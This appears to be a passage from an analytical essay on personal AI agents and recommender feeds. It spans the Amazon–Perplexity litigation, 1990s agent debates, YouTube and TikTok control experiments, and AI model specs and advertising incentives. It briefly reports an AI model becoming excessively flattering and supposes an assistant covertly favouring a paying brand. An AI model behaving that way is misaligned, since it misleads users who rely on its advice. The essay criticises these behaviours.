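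In March 2026, a court ordered Perplexity to stop its AI assistant from shopping on Amazon (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026), but an appeals court suspended the order a week later and threw it out on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the law against hacking. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. The judges decided that the assistant is a tool and that the person using it is the one who accesses Amazon. They limited the ruling to the evidence they had seen so far, and Amazon may still set terms of use for its site.

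In September the appeals court refused Amazon's request to reconsider. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion, which said that banning Perplexity's assistant "would impair consumer choice". Amazon then changed its approach. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed a new version of its complaint, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

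Some of Amazon's objections are reasonable. It says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, which would be a security risk, although Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without considering their shopping history. Any outside agent bypasses those pages, and that is a large part of the reason to use one, since the shop's own recommendations serve the shop as well as the customer.

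The game with the two CD shops doesn't quite explain Amazon's behaviour, because Amazon is often the cheap shop. It stands to lose control over what customers see. Advertisements designed to catch a person's eye are worth less if an agent reads the page. But Crowston and MacInnes's advice to block early fits Amazon's behaviour well, because most people do not yet shop through an agent and will hardly notice if one stops working on Amazon.

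The August ruling is close to what Maes had in mind, because it treats the agent's visit as its user's visit. But it does not require the agent to be loyal to its user. Perplexity's assistant could quietly favour one brand of toothpaste, and its visit to Amazon would still count as the user's.

### Who takes the bribe?

Much of Lanier's forecast was right. Sellers have learned to attract programs as well as people, and the rewritten mousepad description was very nearly tailored to a particular program. He was less accurate in predicting that ordinary people would become invisible. Agents that compare prices can bring customers to a cheap, unknown shop, and they can also pass over well-known names. In the experiments by Allouah and colleagues, the models never chose the stapler from Amazon's own brand.

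Lanier's list also includes bribery, but a program has no use for money, so the bribe would have to go to someone else, most obviously the company that runs the agent. Lanier's arms race leaves out this possibility because it puts the agents on the user's side, against the advertisers. Brin and Page worried in 1998 that a search engine could favour companies that paid it, and some makers of AI assistants now sell advertising.

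Operators still have good reasons to fight manipulation, since people will stop using a search engine that returns rubbish. But they have less reason to fight manipulation that they are paid for. Google penalized J.C. Penney for reaching the top of its search results through paid links on other websites, but it would have sold the company an advertisement above those results.

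## Could users see and correct what the agent believed about them?

If an advertiser has fooled an agent or paid its owner, the user's last defence is to notice and correct the problem. This is much easier for people who can read the user model, the agent's stored assumptions about what they like and will do. Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes, who debated agents at two conferences in early 1997, both wanted designers to let users see this model.

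### The debates of 1997

Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982. He and Maes later published excerpts from their debates as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

Shneiderman's main example was FilmFinder, a program that showed 1,500 films as coloured dots, arranged by year and by popularity in video shops. Users moved sliders to remove films that were too long or lacked a certain actor, and the display changed within a tenth of a second. Titles appeared once fewer than 25 films were left. FilmFinder had no user model to correct. A film disappeared only when the user moved a slider, and moving the slider back restored it.

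Shneiderman also thought people would spot things that no programmer had told an agent to look for. Another display plotted 4,700 young offenders in Maryland by age and by the number of days they had waited for a treatment plan. Some odd yellow lines that looked like a bug were in fact young people from one county who had come in on the same day after drug raids and had all received their plans together.

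Maes replied that such displays suited trained users and tidy data, while the web was disorganized and changed every day. A better interface would not always help either, because people do not want to do some jobs at all. She would not repair her own car, however good its controls were. Even when choosing a film, she said, users sometimes want to be "couch-potatoes" and wait for a suggestion. The success of apps that play one video after another suggests that she was right. But users who watch this way give an agent little to learn from except how long they watch.

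Shneiderman's main concern was responsibility. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, a paper from the same year, he complained that designers rarely let users monitor their agents and paid little attention to showing users the agent's current model of them. That makes it hard to say who is to blame when something goes wrong.

In the second debate, for example, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Alan Wexelblat was photographing the event with that camera, and almost all his pictures came out blurred because it focused on a narrow area in the centre of the frame, where there was a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman could divide the blame only because he knew how the camera set its focus. He blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat as its user, and perhaps the manufacturer for not showing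 what was in focus.

By the end, Maes and Shneiderman agreed on a good deal. Maes said that agents also needed a good direct manipulation interface, and that users must understand what an agent does and be able to bypass it. One of her slides advised, "Make the user model available to the user." Shneiderman said that he might have written the slide himself, but that he did not see most agent builders following that advice.

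He also conceded what he called half a point. He said users want the interface to be predictable, but adaptive methods such as collaborative filtering could be useful at a level of the software "below the table". He compared this to a car, where the driver presses the pedal to go while the engine's computer adjusts to the temperature and fuel mixture out of sight.

Feeds later put their algorithms, the part that matters to the user, "below the table", where the user can't see them. The interface is simple, since someone who opens TikTok sees a video and swipes for the next one. But Shneiderman had accepted hidden adaptation only if it didn't interfere with the user's ability to predict what the system will do. A swipe is less predictable than a car's pedal, because it can bring a recipe one day and a street fight the next.

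Shneiderman and Maes both admired Firefly, the music recommender from Maes's company, partly because it had no talking character on the screen. Shneiderman said he could not find the agents on its website, and Maes agreed that the most successful agents were "pretty much invisible". An invisible agent is less annoying than a talking character, but neither debater seems to have noticed that people are also less likely to check what it has recorded about them.

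### Norman's conditions

Donald Norman, a psychologist known for his work on design, set out what would make agents acceptable in *How Might People Interact with Agents* (Norman, 1997), an essay first published in 1994. He argued that people should feel in control, have accurate expectations of what the agent can do, keep their private matters private, and have safeguards against software that runs out of control. An agent should not take expensive or unwanted actions without permission, and people should always be able to trace what it did and undo anything they object to.

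Norman expected users to want full reports at first and to find them annoying once they trusted the agent. But he thought they would still want the option, just as many people look through their bank statement every month although they seldom find a mistake.

Norman's emphasis on the feeling of control is a little risky, because that feeling is easier to provide than actual control. A button that did nothing would make people feel in control until they noticed. Norman wanted users to have actual control too, since he asks for software that guarantees it as well as reassurance for the user.

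Users may also find it hard to undo what an agent has done. Erickson, writing at Apple, points out in *Designing Agents as if People Mattered* that an "undo" command works well when the user has just done something and regrets it. When the software acted by itself, the user may not notice for some time, may not know what it changed, and may describe the problem in quite different terms. In his example, a physics tutoring program switches from equations to diagrams because a student learns better that way. The student wonders whether the program thinks he is stupid and has no idea how to get the equations back. A viewer whose feed has slowly filled with videos about rare diseases has a similar problem, since any video watched in the last month could have started it.

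### Does an open profile kill the agent?

Lanier thought that meeting the demand for an open user model would put an end to agents. An editable profile would satisfy him completely, he wrote, but it would leave no room for autonomy: "You have murdered the agent by exposing its murky guts to sunlight." In his view, an agent differs from an ordinary filter only in the mind of the user. If two programs had identical capabilities, the one whose user took responsibility for understanding and editing it would not be an agent.

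If that is a definition of "agent", nobody can refute it, but it leaves out what Maes meant by the word. Her agents were proactive and long-lived, and they could be both even if users knew what the agents believed about them. A customer who reads a travel agent's notes and crosses out "likes beaches" still has a travel agent. Readers could open and edit the profiles in Sheth's Newt to change what it looked for, and it still searched for articles and bred new profiles while they were away.

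Lanier's claim is more convincing when applied to people who edit everything, because someone who approves each article in advance is doing the agent's job. So an editable profile threatens an agent's autonomy only when users have to correct it so often that they might as well do the work themselves.

A bigger difficulty is whether people can read the profile at all. Malone and his colleagues wanted "glass boxes, not black boxes". This works for rules that users write themselves, as in Malone's mail sorter, Information Lens. Erickson doubted it would work for statistical software and gave the example of DowQuest, a news search service. A user typed a question, and DowQuest dropped the common words and returned the 16 articles that best matched the rest. The user could then pick the good ones and ask for more like them.

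This second step was the most powerful part of DowQuest, but some people never reached it because the first list contained obvious rubbish and they concluded that the service was no good. Others picked an article, found it at the top of the new list because an article is most similar to itself, and decided there was nothing else to find. These users had a working way to correct the program but gave up because they misunderstood it.

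Erickson thought showing people the formula would be futile and letting them adjust it would probably lead to disaster. He suggested that designers might instead offer a "fictional" model that gave users the right expectations. This is sensible advice for a search service whose customers pay for good results. It is more worrying for a feed, because the feed's owner may prefer a flattering fiction to a useful one. It is also hard to reconcile with Norman's call for accurate expectations.

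A modern recommender's profile of a person is harder to inspect and correct, because it consists largely of long lists of numbers that no one can read. A company can translate these numbers into a few topics and let users edit them, as makers of AI assistants do with written memories. But the topics only summarize the profile, and the parts they leave out may still affect what users see.

### Act, ask or do nothing

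Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research tried to combine the two sides of the debate. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a program that read each email as its user opened it and estimated the probability, *p*, that the user would want to schedule something. LookOut could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

To choose, it needs to know how good or bad each outcome would be. Horvitz measures this as utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected utility of acting is:

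EU(act) = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form, and LookOut should pick whichever option has the highest result. Suppose a user's utilities are these:

| | The user wants an appointment | The user does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If *p* is 0.5, acting scores 0.60, asking 0.75 and doing nothing 0.65, so LookOut should ask. Asking and doing nothing score the same when 0.8*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) = 0.3*p* + (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.375. Acting starts to score higher than asking at about 0.71. LookOut should therefore do nothing when *p* is below 0.375, ask when it is between 0.375 and about 0.71, and act when it is higher.

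These thresholds work like "tell-me" and "do-it" in Maes and Kozierok's mail agent, but Horvitz also shows how to derive them and when they should change. An unwanted appointment is more irritating when the user is deep in other work. Lowering its utility from 0.2 to 0 to reflect this raises the upper threshold to about 0.78, so LookOut needs a higher probability that the user wants an appointment before it acts. Design students still learn the rule, which a lecture by Mutlu teaches as "Act, Ask, or Wait".

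Horvitz meant the utilities to be the user's. LookOut came with default values, but people could replace them or set the two thresholds directly. The formula does not require the utilities to be the user's, however. Suppose a video app has to decide whether to start another video, and *p* is now the probability that the viewer wants one. A viewer with the utilities in the first and last rows of the table would want the app to start it only if *p* is above 0.53. The company might value a video at 1.0 if the viewer wants it, at 0.6 if the viewer does not, because it can still show an advertisement, and at 0 if the app stops. By the company's utilities, the app should always start the next video, even when *p* is zero.

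Both calculations use the same *p*, which may be accurate. An open user model would let the viewer correct the app's estimate of *p*, but the app would keep showing the videos because the problem is its objective. Shneiderman and Maes had asked for access to the agent's beliefs, but users also need access to its objective. LookOut gave them access to both. Users of X can read the weights in its ranking formula, which roughly correspond to Horvitz's utilities, but they cannot change them.

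LookOut also learned *p* from the user's behavior, counting a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar soon afterwards. This is reasonable for appointments, since few people open a calendar on an impulse they later regret.

### What YouTube's buttons do

Feeds give users some ways to object. YouTube has "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" and "Dislike" buttons. People can also delete videos from their watch history, which is the closest YouTube comes to the trace-and-undo that Norman wanted.

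Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, tested these four signals for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 22,722 volunteers installed an extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. For each volunteer, the button secretly sent YouTube one of the four signals or no signal. The researchers then paired each video a volunteer had rejected with the videos YouTube recommended afterwards, and research assistants judged whether the two videos were too similar in about 40,000 of these pairs.

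Tubefilter (2022) reports bad recommendation rates of 39% with no signal and 22% with "Don't recommend channel", the most effective button. These rates cover only the video pairs that a computer model had picked out for review. Among all pairs, the rate for the group that sent no signal was only about 2.3%, according to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how the buttons compare, but not of how much of a typical feed is unwanted.

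*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports very different results from simulated users. Each one watched 40 videos on a topic, such as right-wing politics or atheism, and then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic, using the same method each time.

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla's volunteers) | Reduction of the topic on the homepage (simulated users) |
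|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30–45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The "Not interested" button ranked first in the test with simulated users and last in the test with volunteers, most likely because people are less consistent than programs. The simulated users pressed the button repeatedly and watched nothing else. A real person might reject one video about a celebrity's divorce and watch another later, and YouTube would then have to weigh the button against the viewing. The two measures are also hard to compare directly because the simulated test was small, with only 50 recommendations behind each topic's percentage, and the volunteers chose for themselves which videos to reject.

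In the sidebar, where YouTube recommends videos beside the one that is playing, no button had a significant effect for the simulated users. Mozilla also found the controls weaker there than on the homepage. YouTube may give old complaints less weight in the sidebar because it can use the current video to choose recommendations.

YouTube told Gizmodo that its controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. This concern is reasonable, and Sunstein would have shared it. But it sits oddly with YouTube's own practice of selecting videos by topic, and it does not explain why someone who is sick of videos about gruesome accidents should have to keep seeing them.

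Many YouTube users do not know about the buttons for rejecting recommendations. Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed 300 American adults and, after adjusting for age and sex, estimated that 44% of YouTube users had never heard of "Not interested" and about 65% had never heard of "Don't recommend channel". Among those who knew of each button and had received unwanted recommendations, just over 80% had used it. Multiplying awareness by use suggests that somewhat under half of people with unwanted recommendations have ever pressed "Not interested", and fewer than three in ten have pressed "Don't recommend channel".

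Part of the trouble is that YouTube hides both buttons in a menu. Volunteers who had Mozilla's one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for volunteers who had only YouTube's own controls. A few very active people made these averages unreliable, but without those people the rates were 50 and 23, a statistically significant difference. YouTube could probably collect twice as much explicit feedback by moving a button out of the menu, and the volunteers who saw Mozilla's button did not watch less.

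### When the button and the behaviour disagree

TikTok learns mostly from what people watch. It has said in its guidance that the best way to curate the feed is "to simply use and enjoy the app". In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to someone who wants to stop. They worked out how to copy one account's viewing history onto others, so they could treat accounts with the same history differently.

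Three groups of TikTok accounts first watched a lot of cooking videos. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped every video, and 4.75% for accounts that watched each cooking video and then pressed "Not interested". That last share was about the same as for an account with no interest in cooking. When the viewing and the button conflicted, TikTok followed the button, whereas Maes and Kozierok's mail agent would have followed the user's habit.

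The effect did not always last. In 15 further runs with cooking, fitness and sports betting, some accounts stopped objecting after 200 videos and began to watch the topic again. The topic returned in 11 runs for accounts that had only skipped videos, and in 5 for those that had pressed "Not interested".

Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, and the word fits someone who is trying to give up gambling. But someone who was just tired of pasta videos for a week would be pleased to see them back. TikTok receives the same signals from both people. Horvitz recommended asking the user in uncertain cases, and TikTok could tell the two apart with a question that would barely inconvenience the pasta lover, such as: "You told us you didn't want betting videos. Has that changed?"

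Real people also use the button less consistently than these accounts, which used it on every video on the topic. TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press on the video, and neither is an obvious place to look.

### Knobs, by law and by choice

Negroponte's knob would have let readers turn personalisation up or down without objecting to anything in particular. A simple version gives each story two scores and mixes them:

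score = *k* × personal interest + (1 − *k*) × general importance

Suppose a story about a council budget scores 0.2 for interest to one reader and 0.9 for importance, while a piece of football gossip scores 0.8 for interest and 0.3 for importance. With the knob at 0.8, interest makes up 80% of the total, and the gossip ranks higher, by 0.70 to 0.34. With the knob at 0.2, the budget story ranks higher, by 0.76 to 0.40. The knob sets only the weights of the two scores. Somebody still has to decide what counts as important, and for Negroponte that was the staff of a newspaper.

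The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except those run by very small companies, to explain in plain language the main criteria they use to rank items and how users can change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. The first large platforms had to comply from August 2023.

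TikTok's version without profiling shows videos that are popular in the user's area and around the world. It still selects videos by engagement, but uses everybody else's clicks and viewing time instead of the user's own. The law does not require platforms to make a feed without profiling the default, and a company can make it tiresome to use. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to let people in the Netherlands keep their choice of feed, because Facebook and Instagram repeatedly switched them back to the profiled one.

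Most people seem to stay with the ranked feed even when switching is easy, as about three quarters of Gauthier and colleagues' participants on X had done. The option to turn recommendations off is of little use to people who want better ones.

Newer controls let users see or change the profile itself. In 2025 TikTok added sliders that adjust how often each of about a dozen broad topics appears but do not remove any topic. That December, Instagram began showing American users a list of the topics its software had inferred they liked in short videos, and let them add or remove topics. This is very nearly what Maes had asked for on her slide. Threads, owned by the same company, introduced "Dear Algo" in early 2026. A user writes a public post asking for more or less of something, and the feed changes for three days.

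A request in plain language suits people much better than 4,000 sliders, and it lets them say things that no click could express, such as "less politics until after the election". But the request expires after three days, which is short for a considered preference, while the record of what the same person watched has no such limit. The method that Kaplan and colleagues used on TikTok would be a good test of all these controls. Researchers would take two accounts with the same history, ask for less football on one, and keep watching football on both.

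Since 2023, Bluesky, a smaller social network, has let anyone build a feed and let users choose which feeds to follow. A birdwatcher can follow a feed of only bird photographs, ranked by a stranger's formula. Most users will never read that formula, but they can switch to a feed built by someone else. This gives them some say over the utilities as well as the profile, provided that somebody has built a feed that suits them and they can find it.

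## Which of the old assumptions do today's assistant makers repeat?

Someone who wants a different feed on Bluesky has to find one that a stranger built. The companies that make AI assistants promise something closer to the original personal agent. People would tell the assistant what they want, and it would learn the rest.

### The agent returns

Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, predicted such agents in his 1995 book *The Road Ahead* and again in his 2023 essay *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*. In the essay, he defined an agent as software that responds to natural language and uses its knowledge of the user to do many kinds of task. He thought agents had only recently become practical. According to Fortune (2023), he expected that within five years people would say what they wanted in everyday language instead of choosing an app for each task. He also expected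 agents to make suggestions before anyone asked, as Maes had wanted.

Gates was more cautious than most of the early designers. *Bill Gates on why AI agents are better than Clippy* quotes his questions about who would own the data people share with an agent, whether the police could use it against them, and who would pick the agent's values. He wrote that nobody wants "ads related to something they told their therapist agent". The Nightly's *Bill Gates says today’s software is still ‘pretty dumb’* adds that he thought agents would need a new kind of database that could store what they learned about people without sacrificing privacy. Negroponte had wanted his profile bank to do much the same job in 1994, but in 2023 such a database still had to be invented.

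Gates expected some agents to be free and carry advertising, but thought people would pay for most of them, which would give their makers a reason to serve the user. VentureBeat pointed out that his essay does not mention his financial stake in personal AI. By August 2026 he was warning of lost jobs, cyber and biological risks, and systems that people might struggle to control, according to a memo described in Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026).

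Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the most ambitious promise. His public letter of July 2025, quoted by PPC Land, offered everyone a "personal superintelligence" that they could direct "towards what they value in their own lives". *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is 'Now in Sight'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that he saw the real frontier at the level of the individual and hoped superintelligence would help people become who they aspire to be. He was promising to serve people's considered preferences, but Meta's feeds had learned mainly from clicks and comments.

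Osmonbekov (2026) reported for Fortune that a year later Zuckerberg described an agent that works "24/7 on your behalf" and is there when people sleep, lift weights and bake cookies with their daughter. Such an agent would have much better evidence about its user than a feed does, and it could also give advertisers much more information about that user.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Pulse, introduced in September 2025, comes closest to Negroponte's newspaper. It does research overnight and presents the results as cards in the morning, based on the user's past conversations and, with permission, their email and calendar. Users can rate the cards and ask for particular subjects the next day. Negroponte preferred ten good pages to a hundred, and Pulse is similarly short. It ends after a handful of cards because OpenAI wanted it to differ from a feed that keeps people scrolling.

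The other large companies use similar language. Google said in 2025 that it wanted Gemini to be personal, proactive and powerful, and Maes's definition also includes the first two. Microsoft has described its assistant, Copilot, as a companion in its user's corner. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft published a rulebook for its AI in September 2026. Apple agreed in January 2026 to base a more personal Siri on Google's Gemini models, nearly four decades after it depicted an agent in a bow tie.

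### Several masters

An English butler has one employer. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI used a "high-integrity human assistant" as its human comparison, and later that year it used a conscientious employee who reports "to the user or developer". That employee's position differs considerably from the butler's, because the employee may report to a developer instead of the user.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by rules it can vary between products. Instructions from developers, the businesses that build services on the model, come third, and instructions from users come fourth. The lowest rank is for guidelines that a model can drop when the context suggests it.

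OpenAI gives the example of an assistant for a fictional shop called Acme, which has told it not to mention other shops and to steer any questions about them back to Acme's products. When a customer asks to buy a competitor's product, the model should decline and offer to describe Acme's similar ones. Most people would expect this from a shop's own assistant, but the same model can work for the customer in one window and for the shop in another. OpenAI notes that users may not know about the developer's instructions.

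Putting the developer first can also help the user. In another example, a developer sets up a maths tutor to give hints but never full solutions. When a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, it keeps giving hints, and the pupil may be glad of that by the time of the exam. The tutor is like the coach in Kay's 1990 essay, and it works because someone other than the pupil decided its purpose in advance.

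OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". People who expected commercial agents to stay honest could have made the same argument in the 1990s. In both cases, it works only if customers can recognise bad advice and leave. An assistant that has learned a person's habits over several years is at least as hard to leave as the shop recommenders that Schafer and colleagues called sticky.

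OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 but kept this order. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to those constraints. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, similarly ranks itself first, then businesses, then users. It adds that a business may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them.

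Crowston and Malone recommended in 1988 that the user usually be the principal, and that people always be able to find out who the principal is. The companies have followed the second recommendation better than the first. A published chain of command improves on the butler and the travel agent, but the user is not the assistant's most senior principal.

### Who pays?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that advertising would be a "last resort". In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, at first for American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid one. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers, and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. It also promised not to sell conversations to advertisers or to place advertisements near sensitive subjects such as health. Brin and Page had also expressed reservations about advertising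 before Google adopted it, though OpenAI was much more specific about the limits.

Meta can earn advertising money from its assistant without putting advertisements in it. Since December 2025, in most countries, it has used people's conversations with Meta AI to help choose the posts and advertisements they see on its other services. Someone who talks to the assistant about hiking may see advertisements for boots on Instagram, though Meta excludes subjects such as religion, health and politics. Google places advertisements in its AI-written search answers, but said in January 2026 that it had no plans to put them in the Gemini app.

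Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertising. If a person mentions trouble sleeping, it argued, an assistant without advertisers can look into the causes, while one with advertisers also has a reason to consider whether it could sell them something. Anthropic added that the most useful conversation may be a short one. Refusing ads costs Anthropic less than it would cost Meta, since Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and developers, and it promoted the refusal in its Super Bowl commercials. It has left itself room to change the policy, provided it explains why.

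A simple calculation shows why the source of income matters. Suppose each message costs a company one cent in computing. One customer pays $20 a month, and another pays nothing but brings in two cents of advertising per message. The company's monthly profit from each is:

| | 300 messages | 600 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who pays $20 | $17 | $14 |
| Customer who sees advertisements | $3 | $6 |

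If use doubles, the company loses $3 on the subscriber and gains $3 on the other customer. As long as the subscriber renews, the company has no reason to prolong a conversation.

This supports Gates's view that payment helps keep an agent loyal, but subscriptions create other conflicts of interest. A gym profits from members who pay but rarely come, and an assistant's maker could save money by giving subscribers answers that cost less to produce than the ones they need. Habitual users may also be more likely to renew, so the company could still want subscribers to use the assistant more than they would choose to on reflection. And a company that charges businesses by the amount of text a model produces earns more from longer answers.

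### What an assistant remembers

Since 2024 ChatGPT has kept a list of saved memories that users can read and delete. In April 2025 OpenAI also let it draw on all of a user's past conversations, but did not give users a complete list of what it took from those conversations. Users could therefore check the saved memories more easily than the conclusions ChatGPT had drawn. The advice on Maes's slide, "Make the user model available to the user", would have applied to both.

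*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises a new section on memory in the October 2026 Model Spec. Under this section, a model should distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred, and should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference. For example, someone who asks for a very short answer while running for a train may want a long one that evening. A model should also not claim to have saved or deleted something when it does not know whether it has.

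Inferred preferences may never override explicit instructions from the same or a higher level. This rule would help the manager who wanted to answer complaints the same day but usually left them for a week. Maes and Kozierok's mail agent would eventually have dropped this intention, but an assistant that followed the new rule would give it priority however often the manager failed to act on it.

Some of the examples involve situations that a 1990s agent could hardly have faced. If a user has told ChatGPT that she is pregnant, it should not reveal this in an email it drafts to her colleagues. An agent that pays bills automatically should ask first when the bank details on a bill have changed. Horvitz's formula could also support asking about the bill, because the payment may well be genuine but a mistake would be expensive.

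Users should also never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalisation, and a model should answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly. This may be difficult even for an honest model, because when a language model explains why it recommended a hotel, it generates more text, which may not describe the calculation behind the recommendation. Newt's readers, by contrast, could open a profile and see the keywords that had selected their articles.

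The rule covers only what the model does. If another part of a company's software uses the same conversations to choose advertisements, the assistant can truthfully explain its hotel recommendation without having any information about the advertisement below it.

### What the makers say they optimise

The early texts describe what an agent would do in some detail, but rarely state a quantity it should increase. Horvitz's table of utilities is an exception. Negroponte's butler simply serves well, and agents in Maes's electronic ecosystem survive if they are "of service" to users or to one another. These descriptions did not specify how to measure success, and companies later measured it in clicks and watch time.

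Today's assistant makers can look back on the history of feeds, and they say what they want to avoid. In October 2025, under the heading "No other objectives", OpenAI told its models not to pursue revenue or upselling for the company. In its example, a user on the free plan is curious about upgrading but is short of money and mostly wants coding hints and help with emails. The model should compare the plans and say that the free one may well be enough. It may still recommend a paid plan to someone whose needs clearly call for it.

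OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the same section as a commitment to optimise answers for user benefit and "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" is necessary, since someone who spends three hours learning Spanish from an assistant may be using it well. But it brings back the problem of the potato chips, because the company has to decide which hours were beneficial. If it judges by whether people return, it will count some non-beneficial hours as beneficial.

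Anthropic addressed the same problem in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. The company wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging, so that people come back because they gain something and not out of compulsion. This is close to Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between a user's reflective and impulsive sides, but the constitution gives no way to tell from the outside which side brought a particular user back.

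The October 2026 Spec goes further than the early texts on what to do when a person's immediate wish and considered preference differ. OpenAI organised it around five values, and Constantin reports that the company calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. The others are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI uses "human agency" to mean people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

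In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the spec's central passage. OpenAI does not want a model that follows instructions only literally or "optimizes for immediate approval". Nor does it want one that privately decides what someone "really" wants, which would risk paternalism. The model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think things over. If someone is about to send an angry email, it can point out that they may regret it. But it may not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

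This is a good answer to Maes's question about who defines "better": the user does, after hearing the assistant's view. It works well for an email, where the assistant can raise a concern once and then do as the user wishes. It is harder to apply to small choices that add up, such as whether to talk to the assistant for another half-hour each evening. Being asked every time would be unbearable, but if the assistant never asked, the habit would grow. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

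Today's models also fall short of their makers' rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, but the company admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. One of its examples of a broken rule is the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering.

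OpenAI points out that its Model Spec describes the model and not the whole product. A team could follow every rule in it and still send notifications designed to bring people back, or choose between two versions of the app by how many people use each daily. Assistant makers publish a good deal about how an assistant should behave in a conversation, but much less about how they decide which version of it to keep.

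### Proposals for loyal agents

A company can change the promises in its own rulebook, so several people have proposed ways to secure loyalty from outside the company. One proposal borrows from the law on doctors and lawyers, who, as fiduciaries, must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies that collect people's data should owe them similar duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. The idea suits an assistant better than a social network, because people confide in an assistant and rely on its advice.

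Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders. A company that depends on advertising can hardly be loyal to both its shareholders and its users. A law could settle the conflict by putting users first, since shareholders cannot require directors to break the law. But the law would not change much unless the duty it imposed was strong enough to threaten the advertising business.

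Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect agents owned by the big platforms to increase surveillance and make it harder for people to leave. They want users to control their own agents instead, which would require public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms do not own. They also call for open technical standards and for rules that stop platforms from shutting out other people's agents, as Amazon has tried to do.

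But controlling an agent takes work. Most people seem to stay with X's ranked feed, and they would probably leave their agent on its default settings too. Whoever chose those settings would then have much of the power that the platforms have now. Even an agent that its user fully controlled could be wrong about what they want if it learned from their habits.

In the Solid project of Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, people keep their information in a personal store, called a pod, and apps must ask permission to use it. He has also imagined an assistant called Charlie that would work for its user as a doctor or lawyer does. A pod would make it easier to change assistants, because the new one could read what the old one had learned. But as with Negroponte's profile bank, a company that has read the data can keep a copy, and an assistant with full permission can still give advice that suits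 its maker.

Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, is working with researchers at Stanford on how to build loyal agents and check that they are loyal. Independent tests would help customers recognise bad advice, which competition depends on. But a small bias is hard to detect. Suppose an assistant recommends a brand of mattress in 20% of conversations, and in 22% after its maker signs a deal with the brand. By a common rule of thumb, the number of conversations the testers need before and after the deal is:

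*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² = 16 × 0.21 × 0.79/0.02² ≈ 6,600

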